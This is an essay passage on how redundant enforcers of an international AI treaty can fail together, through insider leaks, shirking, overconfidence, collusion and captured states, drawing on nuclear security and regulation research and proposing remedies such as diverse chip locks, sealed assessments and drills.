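An extra component can fail in a way that disables the others. Farnam Street quotes Sagan's example of a jumbo jet on which 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all power is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, and 11.5% with three. Beyond two engines, the added risk of such a failure outweighs the benefit of another engine. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

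Duplicate guards can fail together if an insider helps the attackers. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In an AI regime, an official might tell a violator, for money, about a flaw that defeats the off-switches. If five governments knew about the flaw and each had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 4.9% a year. With 100 governments, it would be 63%. The regime could let many states hold keys but tell only a few how the locks worked, though the other states would then have to trust that their keys worked.

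Sagan called the next problem social shirking. Guards who know they have colleagues may leave the work to them, a problem that doesn't arise with duplicate brake circuits. A government asked to halt a powerful country's AI project would have good reasons to let someone else act first, since acting would make an enemy and the government might turn out to be wrong. The institution might also neglect its inspections, and national agencies might cut their budgets, because each was relying on the other.

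Suppose one government would stop 70% of dangerous projects. The regime then replaces it with five governments, at least two of which must act to stop a project. If each relied on the others so much that its chance of acting fell to 40%, the five would stop only 66%. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) notes that previous analyses of duplicate agencies missed such collective action problems because they took the agencies' behaviour as given. Ting's model lets agencies disagree with the government that created them and choose how hard to work.

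Sagan's remaining concern was that people become overconfident and take bigger risks when they trust a backup. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen a rubber seal in its booster rocket. Four managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

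AI 2040 Plan A could encourage a similar mistake, because it relies on MACD to make rapid compute growth safe. If the threat of mutual destruction proved empty, the world would be in more danger than if it had never relied on the threat and had built fewer chips.

Bunn accepted Sagan's warning but did not think it proved that sites should have fewer guards. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard stops 75% of attacks, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56%, and six stop none. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15% of what remained. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks, and larger groups do worse only gradually. No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth.

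Bunn also saw benefits in a larger guard force. One traitor among five guards might decide a battle, but one among 20 probably would not. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task, as the United States does with nuclear weapons. Guards who feel outnumbered may run away, and a small state may likewise refuse to confront a great power until others join it. Adding enforcers could therefore make each one braver rather than lazier, though nobody knows how many it would take.

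*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later tested Sagan's three problems together in a computer simulation. Managers of imaginary facilities kept hiring guards until they felt secure. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the managers hired more guards. Shirking alone only wasted money, but it made infiltration worse because managers hired even more people. Overconfidence alone did no harm either, but it led managers to keep adding dangerous facilities until a little infiltration was enough to cause a crisis. Security recovered when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more. The model's numbers are assumptions, but its remedy is sensible for an AI regime. Each new keyholder should come with more people to vet its staff and check its equipment.

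### Enforcers who make a deal

Enforcers may also fail together on purpose. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort found that dividing tasks and information among several regulators can protect against capture, even if all of them are self-interested and may take bribes from the company they supervise.

In a simplified, hypothetical example, a company has broken two rules. It will lose $10 million if one violation comes to light and $12 million if both do. An inspector who has found both can demand up to $12 million for silence, so a government would have to offer a reward of about that size to keep the inspector honest.

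Now suppose one inspector reads the electricity records and another checks the chip registry, and neither knows what the other has found. If the registry inspector stays silent, the electricity inspector's silence saves the company $10 million. If the registry inspector reports a violation, the company loses $10 million anyway, and the electricity inspector's silence saves it only $2 million. The electricity inspector can therefore ask for at most $2 million if the company is to accept the bribe in either case. The government can then keep both inspectors honest with rewards of slightly over $2 million each, for a total of about $4 million instead of $12 million.

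Laffont and Martimort found that the result holds under several changes to the model, as long as inspectors make offers that are safe in this sense. An inspector willing to gamble could still demand $10 million. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found a drawback to dividing the work in a related model. Two regulators leave a company with less profit from its private information than one would, but they also make its production less efficient.

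An AI regime would lack two things that Laffont and Martimort's theory assumes. Their regulators answer to a superior who designs the system and pays the rewards, but no government stands above the United States and China. Their regulators also don't know what their colleagues have found, whereas diplomats talk to each other all the time. The theory is in tension with redundancy because it gives each regulator a different part of the evidence, while a redundant enforcer needs enough evidence to act without the others. Short halts would ease this tension if an enforcer could order one on partial evidence.

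A critic of Plan A described a larger kind of collusion. For any plan that prevents an AI disaster without concentrating power, the critic argued, a similar plan would prevent the same disaster but leave the power with whoever carries it out, and the governments concerned would rationally choose the second plan. For example, Plan A promises not to keep records of some people's conversations with AI. Washington and Beijing could both drop that promise and keep the rest of the plan. Neither would threaten to destroy the other's data centres over it, because neither would be worse off.

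Duplicate enforcers protect only the rules that at least one of them wants to enforce, which seriously limits redundant enforcement. Rival governments have strong reasons to stop each other from building superintelligence, but much weaker ones to protect each other's citizens. The critic thought an alert public could in theory insist on the better plan but very much doubted it would, and concluded that only a full halt to advanced AI could avoid concentrated power.

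Kokotajlo answered that power can be more or less concentrated. He argued that a consortium of several governments would be much less bad than a single dictator, and that some of those governments would still be democracies because open research had made AI-assisted coups harder. He granted that the technology tends to concentrate power whatever anyone does. Another critic doubted that smaller democracies would have much say in the consortium, because China would object to being outvoted.

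Kokotajlo is right that the number of governments matters. A dissident persecuted by one government may find refuge under another, and agreements among rivals often break down when one sees an advantage in cheating. Members of the oil cartel OPEC, for example, have regularly pumped more than they promised. But this only defends the consortium as the lesser evil, and doesn't show how citizens could make the governments keep the promises that protect them.

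Self-interest might protect some of those promises anyway. One participant in the discussion expected that European governments would want to use AI with their state secrets. So they would audit it jointly to make sure that no government could spy on another, and the public could then use the same service. A sceptic replied that Europe would probably not offer such privacy to foreigners.

### States that cannot police their own companies

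A state may fail as an enforcer without making any deal abroad, if the companies it should regulate have captured it or its leaders want the forbidden project. A blog post from a policy hackathon, closer to an informed opinion than a full study, examines this problem in China. It critiques *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan includes a 20-year ban on the most powerful AI models and relies on independent national regulators that could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

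The critique argues that Chinese regulators could not be independent in this sense, because central government, local officials and businesses can all put pressure on them. A regulator might start by overlooking a small omission in one company's report and later help the company hide a forbidden project. Local officials are a particular weakness because their careers depend on growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a prized AI company could be tempted to do the same.

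Beijing's inspectors were a useful second enforcer against local officials, but they would be no help if Beijing itself wanted the project. Two offices that take orders from the same leader can catch each other's mistakes, but they can still fail together if that leader orders them to ignore a violation. Offices under the same leader should therefore count as one enforcer in a treaty.

The critique recommends that a treaty call for competence and verifiable results from China instead of independence. Its example is civil nuclear power, where the IAEA inspects alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. It also suggests using the Party committees inside technology firms to enforce safety rules, with the caveat that more central control carries its own risks. Foreign inspectors matter most in this arrangement because they would be the only enforcers in the country who did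 not answer to Beijing.

China's willingness to enforce the rules might also change. It has a reason to comply while it depends on imported chips, but it will have less to lose by breaking the treaty once it can make enough advanced chips at home. The same is already true of the United States, and the critique suggests that Washington and the leading American companies may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than China.

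Europe has conflicts of interest too. Lawfare describes how France backs Mistral AI as a "national champion" and used much of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to promote it. If Mistral broke a treaty limit, French officials would have to halt a company that their government had presented as the answer to American dominance. They might find it much easier to vote to halt an American competitor.

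A captured state can therefore cause both a missed stop at home and a false stop abroad. Broad membership reduces this problem, because most countries have no leading AI company to protect. Peru, for example, would have little commercial reason to shield one, though it might depend on a great power for evidence.

### What it costs to restore independence

The most direct remedy is for the enforcers to use different equipment. A treaty could require at least two designs of chip lock, signing devices from several countries, and monitoring models from companies that do not share training data. If someone broke one lock, the regime could still halt the chips that used the other. Each design would need its own engineers and tests. A violator would concentrate its work on whichever chips had the weaker lock. The regime would also have to keep enough of the world's chips under each design that it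 could survive losing control of one.

Having governments judge the evidence separately would cost less. Each could record its opinion of a suspicious project under seal before seeing any other government's, and state in general terms where its evidence came from. A panel with access to the secret evidence could warn the council when, for example, five reports relied on the same informant. These steps would take hours or days that a regime might not have, and poorer states would need money for analysts. Governments would also have to trust the panel with some of their most valuable secrets.

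To discourage shirking, the treaty could assign each case to a few governments by lot and require them to decide by a deadline whether to act, and to give reasons. The other governments would keep their right to act. The chosen governments could not wait for someone else to go first, but whoever had captured the governing body would know which ones to threaten.

Drills could show how often the enforcers fail together. American nuclear sites have to undergo mock attacks, and Bunn proposed using the results to measure how a guard force's performance changes with its size. An AI regime could stage a fake forbidden project and see which members noticed it, whether they voted, and whether the off-switches worked. Guards who know that an attack is a drill are unlikely to shirk, so an unannounced drill would be more realistic, but it would also be dangerous. In November 1979, a training program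 was fed into American warning computers by mistake. The computers showed a large Soviet missile attack, and the air force launched interceptors before officers found the error. In a regime with MACD, a few officials on each side would have to know about every drill in advance.

Outside groups could watch for collusion that the enforcers did not want to report. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) considers regulators who side with industry and public hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge their decisions. The value of such hearings depends on how effective the groups are. An AI regime could let scientists, privacy groups and rival companies demand a hearing when the agency approved a project or broke a promise to the public. These groups would need access to the agency's records, and companies would sometimes use the hearings to delay competitors.

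The regime could also choose keyholders that distrust each other. Argentina and Brazil make good inspectors of each other's nuclear plants for this reason, and pairing the United States with China, or India with Pakistan, would similarly make it hard for one captor to control both keyholders. Rivals are less likely than other governments to cover for each other, but they are also more likely to halt each other's harmless projects. A regime that relied on them would need quick hearings for the accused and compensation for wrongful halts, and the rivals would have to agree in advance on who would judge those claims.
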